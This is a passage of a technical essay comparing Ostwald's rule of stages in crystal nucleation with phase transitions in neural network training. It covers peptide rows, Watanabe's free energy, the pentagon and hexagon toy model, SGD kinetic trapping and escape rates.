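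The structure of the liquid explains the difference. Most atoms in it have three neighbours, as in graphite, whereas atoms in diamond have four. Near 15 gigapascals, the liquid's density is also about midway between those of the two solids. When graphite nucleated, a low-density region formed first and became ordered only afterwards, contrary to what classical theory assumes. In diamond nuclei, the atoms packed together and ordered at the same time. The classical formula fitted the nucleation rates of both solids, so a good fit does not establish that nucleation followed the classical mechanism.

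Once graphite formed, it did not turn into diamond during the simulation, because the barrier was too high to cross in the time available. In experiments, graphite turns directly into diamond at 12.5 gigapascals above 3,000 kelvin, so Donadio and colleagues expect graphite to be a long-lived stage on the way to diamond. The evidence that graphite forms first comes from simulation, and the highest pressure at which it crystallised varied between 13 and 15 gigapascals, depending on the version of the force model.

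### Peptide rows without a nucleation barrier

The surface argument applies only if a crystal's boundary grows as the crystal does. A single row of molecules has two ends whatever its length, so lengthening it adds no boundary and there is no critical size. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Building Two-Dimensional Materials One Row at a Time*, confirmed this for peptides, short chains of amino acids, on the mineral molybdenum disulfide. The peptides formed flat crystals one row after another, without a free-energy barrier. If classical theory were the only explanation for Ostwald's rule, there would be no reason to expect the rule to hold for substances that grow in rows.

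Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Ostwald's Rule of Stages in one-dimension*, tested this with the same seven-unit peptide on graphite. They watched the surface under water with an atomic force microscope, which traces the height of a surface with a fine tip. The peptide formed metastable islands about 0.6 nanometres high and stable islands about 0.8 nanometres high. Which form dominated depended on the peptide concentration and on time.

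| Concentration | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 µM | Only the stable form | No metastable form |
| 4 µM | Metastable islands within 6 minutes, stable ones after about 31 minutes in the region watched | Metastable islands dissolve as stable ones grow |
| 5 µM | Metastable islands cover the surface within about 10 minutes | Stable form covers most of it after about an hour, and only the stable form remains at about 19 hours |

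The times at 4 µM are when islands became noticeable, not when the first nucleus formed. Faster imaging of a cell that had held pure water showed a few stable rows as early as two minutes after the peptide solution flowed in. Metastable rows formed sooner and in greater numbers, but nuclei of both forms can appear early.

### An order set by rate constants

For rows, the nucleation rate has a simple form:

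J = K(c − c_e)

K is a rate constant that reflects how easily two peptide molecules pair up on the surface to start a row. The stable form has the lower solubility, so (c − c_e) is always larger for it. Since it nonetheless nucleated more slowly at high concentrations, its K must be smaller. The two forms nucleate equally fast at the crossover concentration

c_crossover = (K_M c_M − K_S c_S)/(K_M − K_S)

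where the subscripts M and S stand for the metastable and stable forms and c_M and c_S are their solubilities. Suppose that K_M is five times K_S and that the solubilities are 2 and 1. The crossover is then (5 × 2 − 1 × 1)/(5 − 1), or 2.25. Between concentrations of 1 and 2, only the stable form can nucleate. At 2.1 both can, but the stable form does so about twice as fast, with a rate of 1.1 against 0.5. At 4 the rates are 10 for the metastable form and 3 for the stable form, and at very high concentrations the ratio approaches 5 to 1. The experiments place the real crossover somewhere between 1 and 4 µM.

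If the metastable form nucleates at a rate of 10 and the stable form at a rate of 3, the first nucleus would be metastable 10 times in 13, or 77 percent of the time. The metastable form reliably dominates a surface with thousands of rows, but on a patch with room for only one row, the stable form would appear first in nearly a quarter of trials, contrary to Ostwald's rule.

The rate constant K falls exponentially with the activation energy, the energy needed for the molecular rearrangements that start a row. Chen, Xia and colleagues suggest that the stable form has the smaller K because a molecule joining a stable row must stretch further out of its coiled shape and push more water off the surface. They expect less stable forms to have larger rate constants in general, because weaker bonds usually have lower barriers to forming, but they think it unlikely that this holds for every substance.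 They infer the order of the rate constants from the order in which the forms appeared, so the experiment does not separately test their explanation.

Ostwald's rule can therefore be explained in two ways. In bulk crystals the stable form usually has a higher surface energy, and in rows it usually has a higher activation energy. Both explanations assume that more stable forms tend to appear more slowly, which experience supports but thermodynamics does not guarantee.

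### How the stable form takes over

The metastable peptide rows dissolved and the stable form grew from the dissolved molecules, rather than the rows rearranging directly into the stable form. This process is called dissolution and reprecipitation. If the metastable form has a solubility of 2 and the stable form has a solubility of 1, both grow while the concentration is above 2. The metastable form stops growing at 2, but the stable form keeps growing and lowers the concentration further. The metastable crystals then dissolve, releasing molecules that the stable form takes up, until the metastable crystals are gone and the concentration approaches 1. In the experiments, the metastable islands shrank in this way when no fresh solution was flowing in.

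A further obstacle at 5 µM was that metastable islands covered the whole surface, and stable rows formed only on bare graphite. Peptides constantly attach to and detach from the ends of rows, so small gaps opened and closed at the boundaries between islands and at defects inside them. Stable rows nucleated in these gaps and spread as the surrounding islands dissolved.

The gaps also affected the final pattern. At 4 µM, new stable rows could drift and rotate on the bare surface, and they settled mainly at about 23 degrees to the metastable rows, with a smaller group at about 18 degrees in the opposite direction. At 5 µM, stable rows that formed in narrow gaps had no room to rotate, and many stayed aligned with the metastable islands around them. After 19 hours the metastable form was gone, but some stable rows still ran in the same directions as the metastable rows had. Two surfaces covered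 entirely by the stable form can therefore differ because of a metastable form that has since disappeared.

In other substances the metastable form helps the stable one more directly. Stoica, Verwer and colleagues (2006), in *Epitaxial 2D nucleation of the stable polymorphic form of the steroid 7αMNa*, watched a steroid's stable form nucleate on a particular face of the metastable crystal, and found that the stable form needed that crystal in order to nucleate and grow. The peptide's stable form, by contrast, never appeared on top of metastable islands, so the way one form follows another differs between substances.

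### Where the rule fails

Hedges and Whitelam tested the rule in a simulation where they controlled every interaction. Particles sat on a square grid, and each could point in one of 24 directions. Neighbours attracted one another, more strongly if they were aligned. Over the range of interest, the vapour had the highest free energy, followed by a disordered liquid and then the ordered crystal. Under Ostwald's rule, the liquid would always form before the crystal.

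With a modest bonus for alignment, the path through the liquid had a barrier about 15kT lower than the direct path, and the particles took it whether they rotated quickly or slowly. With a larger bonus, the order of stability was the same, but the direct path's barrier was lower by about 5kT. Fast-rotating particles crystallised directly, but slow-rotating ones still formed a liquid first, even though this meant crossing the higher barrier. In this case, the phases' free energies and the barrier heights were not enough to predict which phase would form first, because that also depended on how fast the particles rotated.

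Cases where a system skips a less stable form are harder to detect. *Nucleation of a stable solid from melt* (2013) considers a melt that can form two metastable solids, both intermediate in stability between the melt and the stable solid. At low supersaturation the melt turns directly into the stable solid. At higher supersaturation one or both intermediates appear in bulk, and an intermediate that never appears in bulk may still coat the growing nucleus. A direct transition to the stable solid therefore does not show that no intermediate exists.

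A form that nucleates more slowly can still be seen first. In *Nucleation and Growth Kinetics in a Polymorphic System*, Cardew, Cruz-Cabeza and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,434 crystallisations of the anti-inflammatory drug tolfenamic acid in small vials. Its stable form is white and its metastable form yellow, so they could tell the two apart by colour. In most experiments the stable form nucleated faster, and most vials yielded it first. But the metastable crystals took only about a third as long to grow large enough to detect, and in nearly every experiment the earliest vial to crystallise was yellow. Cardew and colleagues warn against explaining the rule by nucleation rates alone, since an observer sees a form only after it has both nucleated and grown.

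Pure yellow crystals then remained unchanged in the solvent for several months. When Cardew and colleagues added seed crystals of the white form and stirred, the yellow crystals converted to it in hours. Only the lack of white crystals to grow from had delayed the change to this more stable form.

Meister (2025), in *Ostwald's step rule*, raises a different difficulty for the nucleation account. Quartz and dolomite do not precipitate from water while it is supersaturated with one of their less stable relatives. Raising the supersaturation should lower the nucleation barrier, yet it does not make them form, and adding seed crystals may not help either. Meister proposes that some barrier to growth, unaffected by supersaturation, prevents them from forming. He argues that if the "nearest" form is the one behind the smallest kinetic barrier, Ostwald's rule becomes a strict law equivalent to the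 Arrhenius law. Read that way, the rule has no exceptions, but it no longer predicts that a less stable form will appear first, and a chemist would have to know the barriers in advance to use it.

Attempts to derive the rule from general principles have not made it a law either. Threlfall rationalises it using irreversible thermodynamics, structural relationships, and statistical thermodynamics combined with structure. The chemist Rutger van Santen proposed one thermodynamic version, in which passing through intermediate phases produces the least entropy. None of these arguments predicts which form appears first when the particles rotate slowly or when one form grows three times as fast as another, so Hedges and Whitelam describe the rule as having no theoretical foundation.

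### What a single network lacks

Training a network differs from crystallisation in several physical ingredients. The comparison in this table is an inference from the chemistry.

| Ingredient | Role in crystallisation | In one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces | Make a small nucleus costly and set the classical barrier | No known boundary between an old solution and a new one whose cost grows with area |
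| Many independent nuclei | Let both forms appear side by side, so that rates become proportions | One setting of the parameters at a time |
| Shared supply of material | Lets the stable form grow until the metastable one dissolves | No material that one solution can take from another |
| Driving force | Free-energy difference between solution and crystal | The slope of the loss, which need not point to the more stable solution |

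Training has no surfaces, so the formula 16πγ³/(3Δg²) cannot model it unless someone identifies what γ and Δg would measure. Training could still follow Ostwald's order of appearance, because the peptide rows did so with only a difference in rates and no surface-energy barrier.

The lack of many nuclei in a network has a larger effect. A surface can hold both peptide forms, so the stable form could start in a gap while the metastable form covered everything else. A network in a poor solution has no separate region where a better one can form, so it has to change its own parameters until they compute the better solution. The peptides, by contrast, came apart and started again from the dissolved state. Training several networks from different starting parameters creates independent "nuclei", but the runs do not interact, so a run that finds a better solution does not help the others leave worse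 ones.

Within one network, the closest counterpart to a shared supply of dissolved material may be the remaining training loss, because parts of the network that already predict the examples well reduce the gradient that reaches other parts. A metastable crystal lowers the concentration only to its own solubility, which is still high enough for the stable form to grow. In a network, however, an early solution that fits every training example exactly can reduce the gradient to zero, so training no longer moves towards a better solution unless the objective includes another term.

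A weaker claim may still hold, that the state nearest the starting point forms first. It does not require surfaces, a shared supply or even a barrier. Aykol, Merchant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting emergence of crystals from amorphous matter with deep learning*, provide evidence for it in solids. They simulated disordered solids, cut each into ten thousand to a million small pieces, and moved the atoms in each piece steadily downhill in energy. In a range of materials, the lowest-energy crystals they reached closely matched the ones that form first in experiments. Titanium dioxide formed anatase rather than the more stable rutile, and silica formed cristobalite rather than quartz. In the titanium dioxide piece they followed in detail, the energy fell along the whole path, and a pattern of bonds already present in the disordered solid became the backbone of the crystal.

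This procedure resembles plain gradient descent more than nucleation does, since each piece follows a slope from a random start without help from heat. But Aykol and colleagues used thousands of starts per material and then chose the lowest-energy result, which a single training run does not do. For networks, the claim that the nearest solution appears first also needs a measure of nearness that does not depend on the outcome, such as the distance the parameters must travel from their starting values. Otherwise the first solution to appear would be the nearest by definition. Even with such a measure, the nearest solution may not be the less stable one. In crystals the two are linked because less stable forms resemble disordered matter, but random starting parameters may not resemble poor solutions in a similar way.

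## The solution Bayesian learning prefers and gradient training can miss

A crystal's most stable form is the one with the lowest free energy at a given temperature and pressure. The Bayesian counterpart for a neural network is the Bayes-favored phase, the region of parameter space that holds most of the posterior probability at a given number of data points. This phase depends on the data, the prior and the shape of the loss, but not on any training run, so we can use it to judge whether training missed a better solution. If training ends in another phase, then how easily SGD could reach a solution mattered more than the solution's posterior probability.

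### How the volume around a solution shrinks

In the earlier example, each region's volume stayed fixed as the data doubled. In a network, the volume that counts is that of the settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's lowest loss, because raising the loss by 1/n divides the posterior weight by e. This volume shrinks as n grows.

How fast the volume shrinks depends on the shape of the valley. With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the loss stays below 1/n when w is between −1/√n and 1/√n, so the width falls as n^(−1/2). With a loss of w⁴ the floor is flatter, and the width falls only as n^(−1/4). In general the volume falls roughly as n^(−λ), where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and zero for a direction in which the loss never changes. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ is d/2. Neural networks usually have smaller values,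 because some changes to their parameters don't affect what the network computes. Two solutions of the same network can therefore have different values of λ.

Multiplying the volume by the weight exp(−nL) at the bottom of the valley, and taking minus the logarithm, gives the local free energy formula of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe:

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c

Here L is the lowest loss in the phase, log is the natural logarithm, and c collects terms that change little with n. The full formula also has a term −(m − 1)·log log n, where m is 1 for a simple valley and larger where several flat directions meet. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is zero along two crossing lines and has m = 2. Chen and colleagues, who studied the small network with 18 parameters, fold this term into c. The energy term is n·L, and the entropy term is λ·log n, since λ·log n is minus the logarithm of a volume.

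Now compare a simple phase A with a more complex phase B that has a lower loss and a higher λ. Write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for B's values minus A's. The difference in free energy is

F_B − F_A = n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc

Because ΔL is negative, the loss term favors B, and it grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term favoring A grows only with the logarithm of n. Ignoring constant terms, B has the lower free energy once n/log n exceeds Δλ/|ΔL|. Since n/log n rises steadily for n above 3, the preferred phase switches from A to B only once, at a critical sample size. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gives the same condition and classes the switch as a first-order transition. As when ice melts, the two phases stay distinct and only their relative free energy changes. Near the critical size, the posterior is a mixture of both phases.

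If two phases have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower λ at every n, by a factor that grows as n^Δλ. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* notes that, among parameter settings that fit equally well, the posterior concentrates around the most degenerate ones, which also have the lowest Bayesian generalisation error when n is large.

### Pentagons and hexagons

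Chen and colleagues made the first direct comparison of these Bayesian transitions with the jumps of SGD in one network. Their model comes from 2022 work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who noticed that its loss stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. The network represents each of its six inputs by an arrow in a plane, with two coordinates, and has a bias, an adjustable offset, for each of its six outputs, giving 18 parameters in total. In each example only one input is active, with a value between 0 and 1. To compute output j, the network multiplies that value by the overlap (dot product) between arrow j and the active input's arrow, adds bias j, and replaces any negative result with zero.

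Arrows at right angles do not interfere, but only four fit in a plane. Arrows closer together add unwanted signals to each other's outputs, and negative biases suppress part of this interference. Chen and colleagues proved that arranging the arrows as a regular polygon gives a critical point of the loss, where its slope is zero.

In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network outputs zero for the sixth input. Its loss is 0.06874, of which 0.0556 comes from that input. In the 6-gon, all six arrows form a hexagon. Each input has more interference, but all six are represented, and the loss is 0.04819, the lowest this network can reach.

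Here the learning coefficient λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so one of the 18 directions is always flat. At the hexagon the loss rises along the other 17, which gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon, if the sixth arrow is short and its bias is sufficiently negative, both can vary without affecting any output. This adds three flat directions, two for the arrow and one for the bias, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The hexagon is more complex in the sense that the data must determine three more numbers.

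### Predicting where the posterior switches

The two leading terms of the formula predict a switch at n ≈ 445, where n/log n reaches 1.5/0.02055, or 73. Chen and colleagues include the constants and predict 601.

The constants come from the prior, a bell curve of standard deviation 1 for every parameter, which gives a setting w a density proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/2), where ‖w‖ is its distance from the origin. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, so half its squared distance is 6.38, against 3.62 for the pentagon. This difference of 2.75 makes the prior density about 16 times lower at the hexagon, which needs more data to offset it. At n = 600 the opposing factors almost balance. The hexagon's lower loss favors it by a factor of e^(600 × 0.02055), or about 226,000. The pentagon is favored by a factor of 600^1.5, or about 14,700, for its volume and by another factor of 16 for the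 prior, for a total of about 231,000.

The critical size therefore depends on both the network and the prior. If the prior were twice as wide, the constant would fall to a quarter of its value and the predicted switch would come at about 485 data points. Chen and colleagues note that the constant terms are not well understood. For instance, their approximation leaves out how steeply the loss rises around each polygon. Near the switch, an error of 1 in the difference between the constants would move the prediction by about 55 data points.

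To test the prediction, they sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which moves through parameter space and, given enough time, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sample size they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains from random starting points and kept 3,000 samples. They grouped the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The hexagon replaced the pentagon as the most common form between n = 600 and n = 700.

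This agreement depends on which loss the sampler used. Chen and colleagues' probability model has a factor of one half in front of the squared error, but their tabulated losses do not. With the half, the difference in loss between the polygons is 0.0103. The leading terms then predict a switch at about 1,010, and the constants move it to about 1,320, twice the observed value. The samples therefore fit the losses as tabulated. The sampler may not have matched the written model, but the neglected constants could also have hidden a real discrepancy.

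The formula predicts where the switch happens better than how sharp it is. At n = 1,000 it gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon, so only one or two of 3,000 samples should be pentagons, but Chen and colleagues found a small, distinct cluster of them. Below n = 400, the samples spread so widely that sorting them by polygon became unreliable.

In a smaller version of the network with four inputs, a square reproduces every input perfectly, and it dominated the posterior at every n. With five inputs, the dominant phase switched from square to pentagon as n grew. A variant of the square with one positive bias had a lower loss than the plain square, 0.0567 against 0.0667, but a higher λ. The formula predicted that this variant would never hold most of the posterior probability, and in the samples it never did. A phase can therefore lie between two others in both loss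 and complexity and still not be favored by the posterior at any n.

### What SGD did instead

Chen and colleagues then trained the six-input network with SGD on 1,000 data points, well above the critical size of 601. They started one set of runs close to a square so that the runs would reach high-loss forms early. Seven of 30 random seeds produced a run that moved from one form to another within 4,500 passes through the data. Another 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and lasted 5,000 passes, or 250,000 steps.

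The loss stayed level at values that match the known polygons and dropped abruptly between these levels. Of the seven runs from the squares, three moved to a pentagon and four moved from one variant of the square to another. The longest sequence Chen and colleagues list goes through two variants of the square, then the pentagon, then a form they call the 5⁺-gon. This is a pentagon whose sixth bias is positive, so for the missing input the network always outputs 1/12, that input's average value.

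The loss fell and the estimated λ rose in every listed transition. Chen and colleagues estimated λ by running a short noisy search around the current parameters and measuring how far the loss rose on average. The estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, reasonably close to the exact values of 7 and 8.5. At high-loss forms, however, the search sometimes moved to a region of lower loss, which made the estimate of λ negative.

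The switch from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest transition in the posterior, but it never appeared in the SGD runs. The table gives the free energies of the three forms, calculated from the formula with the published losses, learning coefficients and constants.

| Form | Loss | λ | Free energy at n = 300 | at n = 600 | at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 64.2 | 89.6 | 120.7 |
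| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 70.6 | 95.1 | 124.1 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 69.3 | 89.7 | 113.3 |

At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, the hexagon has the lowest free energy and the 5⁺-gon the highest of the three. Moving from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon lowers the loss but also lowers the posterior probability by a factor of about 30. The 5⁺-gon has lower free energy than the pentagon only above about n = 1,590. The earlier step from square to pentagon lowered both loss and free energy. SGD thus departed from the Bayesian preference both by failing to reach the hexagon and by entering the 5⁺-gon phase at a sample size where the pentagon was still preferred to it.

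Under Ostwald's rule, we would expect each form to be more stable than the last. The square and the pentagon fit that pattern, but the 5⁺-gon does not. If we measured stability by the loss alone, every step would fit, but so would almost any successful training run, because training is designed to lower the loss.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues say that SGD might miss a Bayesian transition if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. They suggest that SGD might still go from pentagon to hexagon, but with a low probability per step.

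Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that when SGD moves from one phase to another during training, there is a Bayesian transition between the same two phases at some sample size. The hypothesis does not cover Bayesian transitions that SGD misses, so the absent step from pentagon to hexagon does not count against it.

If the constants are ignored, the formula gives a critical sample size for a step that lowers the loss only if the step also raises λ. The main prediction is therefore that SGD does not move to a solution that is both more accurate and simpler. A network that first memorised its examples and later found a simpler and more accurate rule could be a counterexample. A second prediction is that if a run makes several transitions in the same order as the posterior does, each step reduces the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the step before.

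The observed transitions mostly agree with the predictions. For the step from a square with one positive bias to the pentagon, Chen and colleagues calculate a critical sample size of about 380, or about 327 without the constants. The analysis was inconclusive for two transitions between variants of the square, because the predicted sample sizes are so small that slight changes in λ or the constants determine whether a transition exists.

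The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound, because the Bayesian counterpart can occur at any sample size. For the step from pentagon to 5⁺-gon, it occurs at about 1,590 examples, although the network trained on 1,000. Neither phase has to hold much of the posterior, because Chen and colleagues count a transition whenever two phases change places in the free-energy ranking. In the table, the 5⁺-gon never has the lowest free energy.

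Bayesian learning and gradient training also depend on different losses. Watanabe's theory concerns the population loss, as *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* points out, whereas SGD follows the loss on its training sample. The polygons appear in both kinds of learning because the two losses have nearly the same critical points. This could explain why both have the same phases, even if their transitions have no other connection.

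### Trapped, or only slow?

The missing switch could mean that the network was in a kinetic trap, but the runs might also have been too short or have started in the wrong place. The shape of the loss gives some evidence for a trap. Chen and colleagues showed that the pentagon is a local minimum where some small changes in the parameters leave the loss unchanged but none lower it. The 5⁺-gon is a stricter minimum, since the loss rises in every direction except rotation. A run that starts at the 5⁺-gon has to pass through higher loss to reach the hexagon.

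The route from the pentagon to the 5⁺-gon, by contrast, need not cross a barrier. If the sixth arrow has zero length, its bias can rise to zero without changing the loss, and raising it further lowers the loss until the network reaches the 5⁺-gon. This resembles a reaction in which the less stable product has the lower barrier.

Longer training may not help a run on the pentagon's flat floor, where the sixth output is zero for every input and the sixth arrow is too short to activate any other output. Every example gives a zero gradient for the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias, so batch noise cannot move them. The other arrows still fluctuate and may occasionally activate the sixth output if its bias is close to the edge of the floor. Far from the edge, the run could stay there however long it trains. A posterior sampler can still move these three parameters because its random steps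 do not depend on the gradients of single examples.

But the sampler also got stuck when there were enough data. At n = 4,000, most of the chains started sampling in the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, and only one of them found the hexagon, so the measured share of hexagons depended mainly on how many chains had started in the hexagon. Chen and colleagues detected this failure with a version of the chemist's test for equilibrium, in which they compared chains with different starting points and required each chain to visit the phases that the others had found. The chains passed this test at the sample sizes used for the main result.

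SGD's noise in these runs was even weaker. Matching the random movement per step to thermal noise gives a temperature of ηC/2B, where C is the variance of single-example gradients in a given direction. With a learning rate η of 0.005 and a batch size B of 20, this is C/8,000. Along the sixth bias at the 5⁺-gon, C is about 0.19, so the noise in that direction is about as strong as a posterior sampler's would be with 41,000 data points. The comparison is rough because SGD's noise differs between directions, but if a chain at n = 4,000 rarely left the 5⁺-gon, there is little reason to expect SGD to leave it within 250,000 steps.

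None of this excludes a rare crossing. If a run stays at the pentagon for 225,000 steps, and the chance of switching is the same at every step, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the average wait exceeds about 75,000 steps. A hundred such runs would raise that lower bound to 7.5 million steps. Late escapes do happen in other settings. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a network that stayed in one state for about 5,500 passes through the data before abruptly leaving it.

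The starting points also limit the conclusion. Chen and colleagues started runs from squares and from samples of the posterior at n = 100, where the hexagon is rare. Starting runs from both the pentagon and the hexagon, like the chemist's two flasks, would be a more direct test. Repeating it with smaller batches or a higher learning rate would add noise, and if the pentagons then switched more often, that would show that noise can carry a run across the barrier.

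The existing runs therefore show that SGD can end in a phase other than the one Bayesian learning favors. Kinetic trapping is the most likely explanation, because the loss around the 5⁺-gon rises in every relevant direction. The runs do not measure how long SGD stays trapped.

### Later tests

Research in 2025 and 2026 has tested the two halves of the comparison, often separately. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The extended formula replaces loss with regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. In the experiment, an agent learned to find a goal in a small grid. The goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes, and in the other episodes it could be anywhere.

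At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed straight for the top-left region, passing through the goal if it could, and finally went directly to the goal wherever it was. At each change the regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose. The pattern of decreasing loss and increasing complexity therefore also occurs outside the polygon network, but it can appear whether or not SGD visits the phase Bayesian learning favors at each stage.

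Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, analysed larger networks that learn from data generated by another network of the same design. Because the target is known, they can calculate the lowest error any learner could reach with a given amount of data. With enough data, the best learner specialises, meaning its internal units line up with those of the target. Training algorithms can instead be drawn to worse solutions, which the theory also predicts.

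Whether a practical algorithm reaches the optimum depends on the target, particularly on whether the target's final-layer weights take only discrete values. Barbier and colleagues' theory identifies the preferred solution, but it covers only trained networks, not how learning proceeds. Their evidence for when training misses that solution comes from experiments.

*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) measures how many updates ADAM, a widely used relative of SGD, needs to achieve a lower test error than a "universal" solution whose weights have no overlap with the target's. It also times a Monte Carlo sampler on the same task, and fits both exponential and power-law curves to the times. If the time grows exponentially with the problem's size, the preferred solution soon becomes impractical to find despite its lower free energy, whereas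 under power-law growth more computation can still find it.

A sampler can miss the equilibrium too, which affects how researchers check such theories. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) notes that sampling from a random start can take exponentially long to reach the true equilibrium, but takes a reasonable time if the sampler begins in the right basin. The experiments therefore start with some of the weights equal to the target's. This tests whether the theory describes the preferred phase correctly, but not whether it correctly predicts how many target features the network learns, because the starting point already contains that number.

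Deliberately adding noise to training makes it more like Bayesian sampling. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how transformers form copy heads, the parts that copy earlier input. It tests the theory by sampling from the posterior with a small-batch version of Langevin dynamics. Success in this test confirms the Bayesian prediction, but ordinary SGD lacks the added noise and may still miss the transition.

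Hennick and De Baerdemacker, in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a theory of what ordinary SGD might do instead. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are harder to reach than others. They find that, under reasonable settings, if SGD settles into a steady distribution within a region, that distribution resembles the posterior at a changed temperature, corrected for how accessible each part of the region is. SGD could then be nearly Bayesian around a pentagon without ever giving the hexagon the probability that the posterior assigns it.

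## Barriers and escape rates in neural network training

None of Chen and colleagues' SGD runs moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, most likely because of a barrier between them. Chemists can use a barrier's height and the temperature to predict how long a molecule will stay behind it. If a similar law held for SGD, researchers could estimate how long a network would stay in a worse phase, and shorten that time by changing the learning rate or batch size.

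### Kramers' escape rate

The Arrhenius equation leaves A, the number of attempts per second, as a constant to measure. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers calculated it for Langevin dynamics. For a valley in one dimension, the escape rate is

k = [√(h₀·h_b)/2π] · exp(−ΔE/T)

Here ΔE is the barrier height, T is the temperature in energy units, h₀ is the upward curvature at the valley floor, and h_b is the downward curvature at the top of the ridge. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) uses h₀ = 8 and h_b = 4. With ΔE = 1, the average wait is about 165 time units at T = 0.2 and about 24,500 at T = 0.1. The formula is exact only when T is far below ΔE, so the value at T = 0.2 is approximate.

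In many dimensions, the factor before the exponential also depends on how the valley's curvature compares with the ridge's in every direction other than the escape direction. If the pass is narrower than the valley, most attempts miss it and escape is slower. These curvatures do not change the exponent, so in an Arrhenius plot, which shows the logarithm of the wait against 1/T, the slope is the barrier and the curvatures only shift the line up or down.

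### When SGD's noise acts as a temperature

The temperature T = ηC/2B, used above for Chen and colleagues' runs, comes from setting the variance of the noise in one SGD step, η²C/B, equal to the variance of the noise in Langevin dynamics over a time η, 2Tη. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) used this kind of argument and found that training behaved about the same when the learning rate and batch size were scaled by the same factor. Higher ratios of learning rate to batch size also went with wider minima.

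One premise of the match is that the steps are small enough for the path to look continuous. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) gives a formula for how widely SGD spreads in a valley of curvature h. The variance is 1/(1 − ηh/2) times its small-step value, a factor of 1.11 when ηh is 0.2 and 2 when ηh is 1. At ηh = 2 the steps overshoot so far that the spread has no limit.

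The noise must also be Gaussian, so that the network climbs over the ridge through many small kicks. If a batch occasionally produces a very large kick, the network can leave the valley in a single jump, and the valley's width then matters more than the ridge's height. The review *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as an alternative to Kramers' picture.

The premise that noise is equal in all directions and places fails most clearly. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin et al., 2021) shows that for squared error near a minimum, the covariance of the gradient noise is roughly 2L/B times the Hessian, where L is the current loss and B is the batch size. SGD therefore has strong noise along sharp directions and almost none along flat ones, and its noise shrinks as the loss falls.

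Even so, a single temperature can describe SGD quite well within one valley. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, at a constant learning rate and then lowered the rate over the last 1,000 steps. The final loss fitted 3.145 + 110 × the final rate, as one would expect if the network fluctuated within its valley with an energy proportional to temperature. The fit failed at the smallest final rates, where the loss rose again because the rate had fallen too fast for the fluctuations to settle. The experiment did not test whether noise carries a network out of a valley.

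*On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that the ratio η/B controls training only below a critical batch size. In the other two regimes, large first steps or plain gradient descent determine the outcome. Luo and Wang's *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* (2020) finds that the relation in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* may not hold outside the special case that paper assumed. Researchers also define the temperature in different ways. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists alternatives that include the average kinetic energy of the parameters and a nonlinear function of the learning rate.

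Raising the learning rate can even reduce fluctuations, the opposite of what raising a temperature does. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to reverse sequences of 16 tokens. After 1,000 steps they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a linear model it led to larger ones. They explain this by showing that, to leading order, gradient descent with finite steps follows the slope of L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², where L is the loss and η the learning rate. A higher rate therefore also pushes the network more strongly towards parameter values where the gradient is small, and a nonlinear network has many of these.

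Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, tested whether ordinary training settings can act as a temperature. To count as one, a source of noise must be equal in all directions, must not depend on the network's current state, and must lead to the Boltzmann distribution. Dong tried six settings, including learning rate, batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units) and weight decay, and none passed. A higher learning rate speeds up all movement, and after correcting for this, Dong found that it did not help the network cross barriers. Only noise added by hand, equal in every direction, met the criteria.

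### Networks started in a trap

Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times directly in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks had three layers, 170 parameters and no nonlinear units, so each network was equivalent to multiplying its input by a single matrix. The data contained two features, which were independent patterns linking inputs to outputs, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. The loss included weight decay, a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared weights. When weight decay is strong, the loss is lower if the network drops a feature than if it keeps the weights that represent it.

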